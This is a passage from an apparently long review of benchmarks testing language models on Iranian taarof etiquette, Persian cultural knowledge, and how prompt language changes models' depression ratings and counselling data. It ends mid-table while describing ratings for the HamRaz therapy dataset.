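When taarof was called for, the best models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. When it was out of place, a plain, friendly reply was usually enough, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model knows anything about Iran. Overall accuracy, 52.0% to 56.2% for the five models, is also a poor guide, because a model that performed taarof correctly every time, even when it was out of place, would score about 70%. Groups of 11 give only rough averages, but the gap of almost 40 points between native speakers and non-Iranians is probably too large to be due to chance in who took part.

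Some non-Iranians mistook ritual insistence for aggression. In one scenario, a host who has already offered chocolate several times says, "I won't take no for an answer." According to the answer key, the guest should accept out of respect, but one participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!"

The models' incorrect replies were seldom rude. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that classifies text by politeness. It rated 84.5% of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the Persian expectation. In one scenario, a student praises a classmate's handwriting, and the model, playing the classmate, thanks the student and says it has practised a lot. This would be gracious in English, but the benchmark's answer key requires modesty. A developer who relied on a general politeness score would miss such mistakes.

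All these model scores come from English prompts. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% on those that called for taarof. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. Llama 3 did best in English but reached only about 54% in Persian, well behind DeepSeek V3. The English results therefore understate how well these models handle taarof in Persian, and they are a bad basis for choosing a model for someone who writes in Persian. DeepSeek V3 was still 13 points below the native speakers, but the comparison is inexact because the human scores come from the English version.

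Accuracy also varied with the topic. All the models did best with gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also involves refusing a gift at first. Compliments and requests were the hardest. People are often expected to hint at a request, but models tended to ask directly, though politely.

### Gender in the replies

To see whether gender affected the replies, Gohari Sadr and colleagues made 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the gender of a character and had the same expected reply. Every model did better when speaking to a woman. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o (43.6% against 30.9%) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (46.4% against 32.7%).

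Iranians may use more taarof with women, so a gender gap alone doesn't prove that the models are biased. The reasons the models gave are more revealing. GPT-4o correctly declined a female co-worker's offer to share her lunch, but its reason was a stereotype, that sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders". It also insisted on paying a restaurant bill because men customarily pay. The models often assumed they were playing a man, although the prompts hadn't specified their character's gender.

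A yes-or-no score can't distinguish a reply like this from one that shows an understanding of taarof. In counselling, the explanation could do more harm than a missed ritual, because a woman asking for help might hear that Iranian custom restricts her in ways it does not.

### Training a model in taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to train Llama 3 8B to follow taarof. They used 345 scenarios for training and 105 for testing, and kept the three versions of each original scenario in the same set so that the test wouldn't include near-copies of training scenarios. The training set contained 532 replies labelled suitable or unsuitable, some from the five models and others from GPT-4.

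The study compared three methods of getting suitable replies from a model. The simplest was to put 12 worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate suitable replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies.

| Llama 3 8B on the test scenarios | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
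|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 57.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The gains of 21.8% and 42.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points on the scenarios that called for taarof. In relative terms, supervised fine-tuning increased the number of suitable replies in those scenarios by 59%, and DPO more than doubled it. Scores also rose where taarof was out of place, so the model hadn't simply learned to decline everything. The gain from 12 examples suggests that the model already contained some relevant information that it wasn't using.

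The size of the gains is less certain. The 105 test scenarios are variations on only 35 situations. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 93.5% on the training scenarios that called for taarof but 59.0% on the new ones, which means that much of what it learned did not carry over. After DPO it did worse on the training scenarios (68.4%) than on the new ones (79.5%), which is unusual and may mean that the test situations happened to suit it. GPT-4 both wrote some of the replies used in training and marked the results.

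The models still made mistakes after both kinds of training. For example, when an elderly neighbour offered strawberries, the fine-tuned model, playing a child, accepted at once instead of declining first. The benchmark stops after one reply, so it can't test whether a model would decline twice and then accept at the right point.

### Accepting customs and rejecting breaches

A model can recognise a custom when someone follows it but fail to notice when someone breaks it. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat) presents DivanBench, a benchmark designed partly to detect this failure. It has 315 questions: 100 on facts, 53 on applying customs in a scenario, and 162 yes-or-no questions arranged in pairs. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters a family gathering. Everyone younger stands up in one version, and in the other they greet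 her warmly but stay seated. For each version, the model must say whether they followed Persian tradition.

The table gives the results on the pairs for the seven models tested, all fairly small and open to download. The last column averages the other two. A model that answered "yes" every time would score 100%, 0% and 50%.

| Model | Accepts proper behaviour | Rejects a breach | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
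| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 43% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 31% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 48% | 61% |
| Dorna2 8B | 91% | 30% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 84% | 19% | 51.5% |
| Aya 8B | 57% | 38% | 47.5% |

Six of the seven models were more likely to accept than to reject. Someone who asks such a model whether a relative's behaviour is normal in Iran might get a "yes" whatever the relative did.

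Dorna2 is Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Persian. Sakhaeirad and colleagues emphasise that Dorna2 rejected only 30% of breaches, compared with 73% for the original. But it also accepted far more of the proper behaviour, so its average fell by only 7.5 points. The Persian training seems to have made the model much more likely to answer "yes" and somewhat worse at telling breaches from proper behaviour.

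Models score an average of 21 points lower on applying customs than on knowing them. The gap ranges from 15 points for Qwen 2.5 to 27 for Llama 3.1, but some of it may be because the scenario questions are harder than the factual ones. One factual question asks which fruit is a symbol on the table at Yalda, the winter solstice festival. A scenario question asks why a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon, and the answer depends on a traditional division of foods into "hot" and "cold".

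Sakhaeirad and colleagues wrote the questions and the answer key from their own experience of Iranian society. They did not measure whether other Iranians agreed with the key, and they report no human scores. In some families, greeting an aunt warmly from one's seat may be acceptable, so a model's "yes" to that question isn't always wrong.

### Stories with and without options

*PERCUL* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise Iranian customs and objects from 592 short stories that hint at them without naming them. In one story, a girl tells her mother that she came first in an exam. The mother fetches a small container, fragrant smoke fills the room, and she circles her daughter while silently reciting a prayer. The model has to choose "Mother burned *espand*" (wild rue seeds, which people burn to ward off the evil eye) over wrong answers such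 as "Mother lit an incense stick".

Native speakers chose the topics and supplied the facts for the stories. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the stories and the wrong answers, and human editors corrected and selected them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models at 81.7%, followed by GPT-4o at 80.0%, while people scored 93%. The two leading models may have had an advantage on material they helped write, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not used to write it, scored 79.9%.

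Translating the stories into English lowered the best models' accuracy by 6.6% to 14.5%. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues examined the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got right in Persian and wrong in English. About 27% had translation errors, such as translating several kinds of Persian bowl as "sugar bowl". Another 19% had lost a cultural nuance, but 54% were accurate translations. As with taarof, Persian seems to have helped the models connect a situation with the right custom.

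Only a small part of this benchmark concerns behaviour. Its stories include 36 about what is socially appropriate and 56 about visible behaviour, compared with 191 about food. Choosing answers from a list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.2% on social appropriateness, 85.7% on visible behaviour and 56.2% on music.

The task is much harder without a list of answers to choose from. *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) removed the options from the same stories and asked for short answers in Persian. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer meant the same as the one in the answer key.

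| Model | Four options | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.9% | 17.2% |
| Dorna 8B | 44.0% | 9.5% |

Guessing accounts for part of the difference between the multiple-choice and short-answer scores, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The rest suggests that these models often recognised a custom when it was listed but couldn't produce it themselves. People asking for advice don't supply a list of options, so the short-answer scores are more relevant to the replies they would get.

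Iranmanesh and colleagues tested 15 models on these stories and on two other sets. One contains 500 questions about everyday life in Iran. The other has 535 about social norms, which they adapted from an existing collection. An example is what people do in a bazaar, where the expected answer is bargaining. These are some of the scores from the GPT-5 judge:

| Model | Everyday life | Stories | Social norms |
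|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 74.5% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.6% | 60.3% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.5% | 57.8% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.8% | 48.6% | 44.3% |
| Dorna 8B | 47.8% | 9.5% | 15.3% |

Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models struggle with Iranian social norms. The low scores may also reflect a stricter answer key. Questions about everyday life have 3.7 acceptable answers on average, but those about norms have only one, usually two or three words long. A model that says people in a bazaar compare prices or chat with the shopkeeper could be describing real behaviour and still be marked wrong. Without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to know how far 44% is from what an Iranian would score.

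The scores also depend on how strictly the answers are matched. Persian spelling and register vary, so a model may write the colloquial *nun* for bread where the answer key has the formal *nan*. When the wording had to match exactly, no model got more than 20.4% of the social-norm questions right. Iranmanesh and colleagues prefer a measure that converts the model's answer and the key's into numbers to compare their meaning. It agreed better with human markers on a sample of answers about everyday life, and the best model scores 49.3% on it for social norms. But on the stories and the social norms, scores on this measure are exactly 5 points higher than the GPT-5 judge's in 29 of 30 cases. Two independent measurements would not normally differ by the same amount so often, so the higher figure adds little to the judge's score.

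### Broader tests and models adapted to Persian

Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues tested 41 models for *MELAC* on 19 sets of questions covering many subjects in Persian, and kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn them in training. They report that only one model scored above 50% on material specific to Iran. This is true of their category for law and religious rules, where GPT-4.1 led with 52.8%, but GPT-4o scored 82.3% in the category for Persian language, which includes proverbs, literature and verb grammar. The result is therefore good evidence of gaps in legal and religious knowledge, but little evidence about manners.

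Even the proverb questions are a limited test of cultural understanding. The model has to choose a proverb's meaning, but the wrong options are the meanings of other proverbs chosen at random, so it can often eliminate them without knowing the saying. The largest set includes questions from Iran's professional exam for psychologists and counsellors, the closest material to counselling in these benchmarks. The main results combine that exam with about 135 other subjects and school mathematics, so they don't measure counselling knowledge separately.

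Heierli and colleagues tested four models on a similar range of tasks, from grammar, paraphrase and translation to factual recall and reasoning by analogy. They also included questions based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures on scales such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The models performed consistently worse in Persian. Their answers also differed systematically from Iranian norms, although Hofstede's scales describe whole countries rather than individuals.

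Several of these tests include Dorna and its successor, so readers can see how further training on Persian affected one family of models. The figures below are accuracy, or averages of accuracy and similar scores.

| Test | Original Llama model | Persian version |
|---|---|---|
| TaarofBench, English prompts, taarof called for | 41.7% | 40.7% |
| PerCul, four options | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| MELAC, all categories (Dorna) | 48.3% | 45.3% |
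| MELAC, all categories (Dorna2) | 49.5% | 47.7% |
| DivanBench, yes-or-no pairs | 68% | 60.5% |

The comparison for PerCul is approximate because Dorna is based on Llama 3, while the score it is compared with is for Llama 3.1. Most of the differences are small, but none favours the Persian version. Developers choosing a model for Iranian users therefore can't assume that one advertised as Persian will handle Iranian customs better. Iranmanesh and colleagues suspect that machine-translated training data and the small size of such models are part of the reason.

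### What an answer key can show

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises TaarofBench and benchmarks that consist only of proverbs as too narrow to measure cultural alignment in general. The scores support this criticism, since they show that skill at one custom is a poor guide to skill at others. In English, Llama 3 8B did better than GPT-4o when taarof was called for, but on the PerCul stories GPT-4o scored 80.0% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.4%. A narrow benchmark is still useful for finding a specific fault, as the comparison with Polite Guard showed.

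A more serious problem for counselling is that an answer key usually treats one kind of reply as correct. Even native speakers missed the expected answer in 18% of the scenarios that called for taarof. According to one of the references that Gohari Sadr and colleagues used, speakers sometimes dismiss the ritual at the outset to invite an honest answer. That is also normal Iranian behaviour, but it is likely to be marked wrong if the key requires the ritual.

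The answer key can conflict with good care. In one scenario, a boss suggests a sushi dinner to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The fine-tuned model, playing the employee, replied that it would choose a place without seafood. This was marked wrong because the employee should at first keep dietary needs private, but a counsellor or doctor has to encourage people to mention such needs.

The models are also out of date. All five in TaarofBench have successors, and there appears to be no published retest on models released in 2026. The newest models in any of these benchmarks are GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. GPT-5 scored 74.5% on the stories without options, which suggests rapid progress, since the best earlier model scored 81.7% with options to choose from. But on the social-norm questions, none of the three did better than the older DeepSeek V3, so newer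 models may not have improved equally at everything.

Finally, counsellors use etiquette and cultural knowledge differently from how these benchmarks test them. TaarofBench puts the model in the role of a guest, employee or neighbour who must perform the ritual. A counsellor more often has to interpret a ritual that someone else describes. Suppose the aunt of the woman with the unwanted suitor has told her, "My home is your home." The aunt may be offering her a place to stay, or she may only be polite. A model that knows how to decline coffee from a boss may still mistake the aunt's politeness for a real offer and advise the woman to go and stay with her. It would be more useful to ask how the aunt said it and whether she has repeated the offer.

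## Experiments that change only the language or the stated culture

In *We Politely Insist*, DeepSeek V3 scored nearly twice as high on the same taarof scenarios when they were in Persian. Researchers have used the same kind of comparison to study mental health. They give a model one case several times, changing only the prompt's language or the stated nationality, and attribute any difference in the answers to that change.

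For example, a researcher could give a model the message about the unwanted suitor in Persian and in an English translation, each time asking how depressed the writer is. To separate the effect of language from that of culture, the researcher would also state that the writer lives in Iran or in the United States, which makes four versions. The researcher would run each version many times because a model's answers vary.

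The main threat to this design is that the translation may change the case. If the translator turns *delam az zendegi sard shode* into "I've lost all interest in life", the English version contains a textbook symptom of depression that the Persian only suggests. A higher rating in English would then be reasonable because the message is different. A translation such as "I'm bored with everything" would instead understate the symptom. To guard against such changes, researchers ask bilingual people to compare the versions, have someone translate the text back, or repeat the experiment with a different translation. Changes of fact are easier to detect with these methods than changes of tone.

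### Depression ratings and advice to see a therapist

*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (Jia, Lam and Wang, 2026) used the four-version design with a short message from a friend who can't concentrate and has no energy. The researchers told ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to answer as a bilingual person from China or the United States would. The models rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist. Two bilingual speakers checked the Chinese translation, and the researchers ran each version 100 times on each model.

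| Average rating | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o: depression | 68.2 | 66.7 | 0.04 |
| ChatGPT-4o: recommend a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3: depression | 62.9 | 40.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3: recommend a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 | 0.70 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in a model's answers that language accounts for, excluding variation due to the stated country. Language barely changed ChatGPT-4o's rating of the friend's depression, but it clearly changed the advice. DeepSeek-V3 gave a depression rating of 40 in all 200 Chinese runs, which Jia and colleagues could not explain. They report an effect size of d = 76.90 for that comparison, though their mean and standard deviation give about 9.2. Neither effect size is informative, because the Chinese ratings didn't vary.

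The stated country had opposite effects on the two models. ChatGPT-4o rated the friend as slightly more depressed in China than in the United States (68.6 against 66.3), and the country made no significant difference to its advice. DeepSeek-V3 was much more likely to recommend a therapist in the United States. Its averages for the four versions follow from the published figures:

| DeepSeek-V3: recommend a therapist | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
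|---|---|---|
| Set in the United States | 72.9 | 56.2 |
| Set in China | 67.1 | 36.0 |

A Chinese speaker in China and an English speaker in the United States could therefore get quite different advice about the same two complaints. However, all 800 answers are replies to one message. Running a prompt a hundred times shows how much a model's answer varies, but not whether the model would treat another message the same way. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

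Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B sort English social-media posts and their Chinese translations into four levels of depression, numbered from 0 (minimal) to 3 (severe). They calculated the error by subtracting the correct level from the model's answer, so rating a severe post as moderate gives an error of −1.

| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
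|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.6% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 41.7% |
| Too severe | 36.9% | 35.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Too mild | 18.5% | 21.7% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Average error | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.49 | +0.45 |

Both models were wrong more than half the time in either language. Chinese prompts led each model to underrate the severity of about three more posts in every hundred, and the downward shift was largest for moderate and severe posts. But the average error was closer to zero in Chinese, because the models usually overrated severity. A developer looking only at average error would prefer the Chinese version, even though it underrated severity more often.

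Xu and Hu first translated the posts with DeepL, then repeated the test with Google's translator. Qwen3 still underrated more posts in Chinese, with 33 underrated only in Chinese and 10 only in English. For GPT-4o, the gap shrank from 43 only in Chinese and 11 only in English with DeepL to 24 and 15 with Google. The repeat used fewer runs, but the change suggests that part of GPT-4o's gap came from DeepL's wording.

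Xu and Hu also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma in people. One measures whether respondents would feel inferior for seeing a therapist. On its five-point scale, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English (a difference of 1.09 standard deviations), while Qwen3 averaged 2.41 and 2.20 (0.27). Stigma scores on most of the other questionnaires were also higher in Chinese, though Qwen3 scored the same in both languages on one. Because a model doesn't go to therapy, its scores show only how the language affects its answers, which is indirect evidence about the advice a user would receive.

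Results were clearer in a practical test, where the models read conversations about a character with depression and decided whether what the participant said was stigmatising. In one conversation, the participant expects violent outbursts from the character and would be on guard. GPT-4o detected 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 detected 54.7% in English and 44.1% in Chinese. When the models labelled a conversation stigmatising, they were right at least 92% of the time in both languages. Chinese prompts therefore made the models miss more stigma without noticeably increasing false positives. Qwen3's gap between English and Chinese was the same size with Google's translations.

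The gap between languages also depends on the model. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), two physicians scored five models' answers to 180 clinical cases in English and French on an 18-point scale. Llama-405B scored 0.91 points higher in English than in French, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.49 higher. For o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, the difference was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.27. The results for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 may therefore not apply to current models.

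### Original texts and their translations

Most of these experiments translated English text into another language, but Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, started with Korean text. They took 200 notes of first psychiatric interviews from a hospital's emergency department, 50 each for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety. The model was a version of Mistral 7B adapted for conversation in Korean and other languages, small enough to run on an ordinary processor inside a hospital. It translated the notes into English, then listed five clues and the two most likely diagnoses for each version of each note.

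| | Korean notes | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 59.0% | 74.5% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first two | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Clues not found in the note | 30.2% | 13.4% |
| Clues relevant to the diagnosis | 34.2% | 42.8% |

With Korean notes, the model seems to have defaulted to bipolar disorder, which was its first diagnosis for 119 of the 200 patients, compared with 45 in English. It therefore identified more of the patients who had bipolar disorder (47 of 50, against 34 in English), but it also gave that diagnosis to 24 of the 50 patients with depression and 29 of the 50 with anxiety. Some of the clues it invented were plausible, such as trouble sleeping in a depressed patient whose note never mentioned sleep.

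Kim and colleagues found about two translation errors per 250 words and judged that none would change a diagnosis. Diagnoses were not significantly worse for notes with many errors than for notes with few. But the researchers acknowledge that the model may have turned Korean idioms into more explicit English terms, which would make the cases easier. Translation can also remove information. For example, Western diagnosis has no direct equivalent of *hwabyung*, a Korean term for a condition in which people suppress anger at an injustice and often feel tightness in the chest or rising heat.

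The trainee psychiatrists who wrote the notes were supposed to use standard terminology, so the notes probably contained fewer idioms than the patients' own speech. A message such as the one about the unwanted suitor could lose more meaning in translation. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can reason worse about Korean psychiatric records than about English translations of them, but weaker evidence that users should translate their own messages.

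Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, measured the damage that translation itself does. They had seven models detect depression or suicidal thoughts in eight collections of posts in Arabic, Bangla, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. They then repeated the test with every post machine-translated into English and back, so that the language stayed the same. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of relevant posts that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

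The best models did well on the original posts, even in Bangla. When prompted to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.91 and GPT-4o scored 0.86. After the double translation, their scores fell to 0.85 and 0.79. Raihan and colleagues conclude that translation lowers scores more in some languages than in others, and that poor translations lower them more.

Their scores don't support this conclusion. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight collections and Claude's by 0.06. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.2's and Ministral's scores each fell by exactly 0.18 on all eight. Yet translation quality varied greatly. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, the Portuguese posts scored 0.86 and the Spanish posts 0.36. Eight separate measurements would hardly ever fall by the same amount, so someone needs to check the scores for translated posts before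 using them to estimate how much translation lowers performance.

### Stating a nationality and a language

Naming a country in a prompt is easier than translating the prompt, but its effect also varies by model. In *We Politely Insist*, removing the mention of Iran from the English taarof scenarios made little difference to the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek V3, but it lowered Llama 3's by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5.

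Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, tested whether adding a nationality and a language to a character description written in English is enough to produce counselling dialogues for another country. They started with 12 fictional patients, each with a score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. They then created four versions of each patient: an American speaking English, a Chinese person speaking Mandarin, a Bangladeshi speaking Bangla and an Indian speaking Hindi. The rest of the description, including life history and social circumstances, stayed the same and in English.

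A GPT-4o-mini "therapist" interviewed each patient in five short sessions. Five other models or copies of models then acted as judges. They read the dialogues of two patients at a time, without seeing the scores, and decided which patient was more depressed. Twelve patients make 66 pairs per language. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, leaving out ties:

| Judge | English | Mandarin | Bangla | Hindi |
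|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 86.4% | 92.4% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | 80.3% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98.2% | 84.6% | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 75.8% | 45.5% | 65.4% |

Every judge did best in English. Xu and Abdullah conclude that adding a nationality and a language is not enough, because the signs of depression become less clear in the new dialogues. They acknowledge that the fault could also lie with the judges, and the Bangla results suggest that much of it does. All five judges read the same Bangla dialogues, and GPT-4o-mini ranked 61 of the 66 pairs correctly, only two fewer than in English, so the dialogues must have kept most of the information about severity. Llama did worse than chance because it couldn't use that information. In Mandarin the two strongest judges also did clearly worse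 than in English, which fits Xu and Abdullah's explanation better, though they ran no significance tests.

No clinician or native speaker read the dialogues. High accuracy would not show that the dialogues suit Bangladesh, because a judge could rank every pair correctly even if the "Bangladeshi" patients talked like Americans in translation. Xu and Abdullah also changed nationality and language together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

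### When a difference is an error

A model may be right to answer differently in two languages. *PersianMedQA* (2025) compared models' answers to Persian medical questions with their answers to English translations. Most models scored higher in English, but they answered some questions correctly only in Persian. One of these concerned antibiotics, for which Iranian guidelines differ from Western ones because of local resistance and the drugs available. The Persian wording apparently led the model to follow Iranian practice. With the Korean psychiatric notes, however, translation doesn't change the patient's illness, so at least one of two conflicting diagnoses must be wrong.

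Advice to see a therapist is harder to classify, because people also give different advice in different languages. Jia and colleagues took their message from experiments in *Culturally Anchored Mental-Health Attitudes* (Heller, Grant and colleagues, 2023). Heller and colleagues randomly assigned native Chinese speakers who also knew English to read about a depressed person in either Chinese or English. The participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the person should get professional treatment.

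| Participants | English | Chinese | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 Chinese people living in the United States | 85.9 | 75.3 | 0.62 |
| 195 people in Beijing | 87.0 | 86.9 | 0.01 |
| 392 people in Beijing | 81.8 | 77.6 | 0.19 |
| 323 people in Beijing | 81.9 | 78.0 | 0.19 |

In the experiment that found no difference between languages, the 195 participants had first read about someone with symptoms of diabetes. Heller and colleagues suspect that strongly recommending that this person see a doctor made participants more willing to recommend a psychologist in either language.

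ChatGPT-4o's language gap of 9 points is within the range Heller and colleagues found in people, but DeepSeek-V3's gap of 24 points is more than twice the largest gap they found. The comparison is rough because the people read a much fuller description than the models did, including two weeks of sadness, sleeplessness and feelings of worthlessness.

The models and the people differ more clearly on severity. Heller and colleagues found no significant effect of language on how depressed participants thought the person was. In the United States, the average ratings were 3.36 in English and 3.32 in Chinese on a five-point scale. Participants saw much the same illness in both languages, even though they gave different advice about it. DeepSeek-V3 rated the illness as milder in Chinese. These human data don't justify that difference, although Jia and colleagues present their severity ratings as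 consistent with the human results.

A model could match the human gap in advice exactly and still give wrong advice. Random assignment meant that similar people read each version, and the person described needed help equally in both. Heller and colleagues explain the gap by cultural norms that discourage treatment and that come to mind more readily in Chinese. In their last experiment, participants who held more strongly to traditional Asian values recommended treatment less when reading in Chinese, but not when reading in English, though the evidence for this pattern is tentative (p = 0.06). If the explanation is correct, a model that reproduces the gap realistically imitates a bilingual friend, which is what Jia and colleagues asked for. But as an adviser, it could pass on the friend's reluctance to someone who needs treatment.

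A reasonable standard would be for a model to judge severity and the need for help the same way in every language, but adapt how it suggests getting help. If someone's family sees therapy as shameful, for example, it might suggest starting with a doctor the family already trusts. By this standard, most of the extra underrating of severity that Xu and Hu found in Chinese is an error. Their instructions defined a severe post partly by clear suicidal thoughts or plans, and a plan is no less serious in Chinese. Research on actual use would be needed to show what happens when a model misses such a post.

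Xu and Hu suggest that the higher stigma scores in Chinese may reflect attitudes in Chinese-speaking societies, but they had no matching human sample to check this. Heller and colleagues' results are mixed. In two of their Beijing experiments, participants had slightly more positive general attitudes to seeking psychological help when they answered in Chinese.

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, had matching human data from 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans favoured emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, over emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. European Americans showed the opposite pattern.

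Six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered the same questions in the role of an American, a Mexican or a Chilean, 190 times for each prompt. All six favoured the connecting emotions for every nationality, so they got the European Americans wrong even though English text about Americans is plentiful. Their answers also varied too little. By a measure of spread, they used the equivalent of about three of the six points on the scale, while people used about five.

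The Latin American prompts were in Spanish, as in the human study. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues switched them to English, all six models matched the human data better. They scored each model on eight patterns, giving +1 for a match, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no clear result, and the totals rose by 1 to 4 points. Much of the gain came from Latin Americans' greater overall expressiveness, a pattern several models had reversed in Spanish. For this task, the difference between Spanish and English was an error, because the Spanish answers were further from those of the people the models were imitating. A shortage of text is an unlikely explanation, since Spanish has far more text online than Persian.

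The form of the question mattered too. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one emotion at a time, it rated the American as more expressive than the Latin Americans, contrary to the human data. When it had to choose between the groups, it chose Latin Americans as more expressive 85.7% of the time. Some of the apparent lack of cultural knowledge in rating experiments may therefore come from how researchers ask the question.

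No one in distress received a reply in any of these experiments. The models rated invented messages, old posts and hospital records, and Heller and colleagues' participants advised on a fictional person. A lower rating in Chinese might mean that a user never hears about therapy, or it might make no difference because the user had already decided whether to go. To find out, researchers would have to follow bilingual users after a model answers them in one language or the other, and record whether they seek help and how they fare.

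## Rated counselling replies in Persian

Two Persian projects come closer to counselling, because their developers started from problems people had posted on Iranian advice sites and scored the replies that models wrote. HamRaz is a collection of simulated therapy sessions, and PsychoLexTherapy is a system that writes replies with a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Mohammad Amin Abbasi and Hassan Naderi worked on both projects and used the same questions, so similar results from the two are not independent evidence.

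### From a posted question to a HamRaz session

Abbasi, Mirnezami and colleagues (2025), in *HamRaz*, collected about 4,000 questions from three sites where psychologists answer the public, and removed names, exact dates and other identifying details. GPT-4o then picked out the questions that suited person-centred therapy, in which the therapist listens, accepts and reflects feelings back instead of giving directions. The remaining 3,400 became sessions in six steps:

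1. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each client, listing emotions, problems, past experiences, habits, hopes and circumstances.
2. It gave half of the clients traits that make real people hard to follow, such as vagueness, mixed feelings or fear for their reputation.
3. It chose the client's likely reactions at each of five stages, from building trust to closing the session.
4. It wrote the session as a story in Persian. Its instructions asked for Iranian norms, such as respect for elders and concern for the family's reputation.
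5. It turned the story into a script.
6. Two model agents went through the script turn by turn. The "therapist" adapted its next line to what the "client" had just said, and the "client" answered in colloquial Persian.

Abbasi and colleagues publish one question and a session made from it. The question's writer gives in too easily when working with others, feels worthless, and then turns stubborn so that people will notice how they have taken advantage of the writer. The writer asks how stubbornness differs from assertiveness. In the session, the client never mentions stubbornness and the therapist never explains the difference. Instead, the client talks about learning in childhood to accept everything in order to be loved, and about a fear of rejection. GPT-4o added both details, which are not in the original message, when it wrote the story.

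The therapist recommends setting boundaries, keeping a journal and celebrating each refusal. Apart from the language, little in the session is Iranian. For instance, nobody mentions taarof, the etiquette that can make it harder to refuse a colleague's request. One session doesn't prove that the data fit badly, since an Iranian therapist might give the same advice, but it does show that an authentic question doesn't guarantee an authentic session.

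In a shorter published session about the same problem, the therapist addresses the client with the informal *to* from the first line, while the therapist in the longer session uses the formal *shoma*. Some clients would find *to* warm, but others would find it too familiar from a psychologist they had just met. In *TalkFa*, which covers everyday conversation, Jamshidi, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) had native speakers review and revise every dialogue that models had helped to write. Abbasi and colleagues describe no such review for HamRaz.

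### The developers' own ratings

To test the data, Abbasi and colleagues trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B as therapists, one on HamRaz, one on scripts that no agents had refined, and one on sessions that two agents had improvised. The researchers then rated the models on cases based on 100 questions kept out of training.

The ratings come in two sets. The first, a 12-item version of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, covers empathy, acceptance and genuineness, with each item scored from −3 to +3. The second, a general score, covers coherence, engagement, fluency, variety of wording, humanness and balance between the speakers, each scored from 1 to 10.

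| Training data | Relationship inventory | General score |
|---|---|---|
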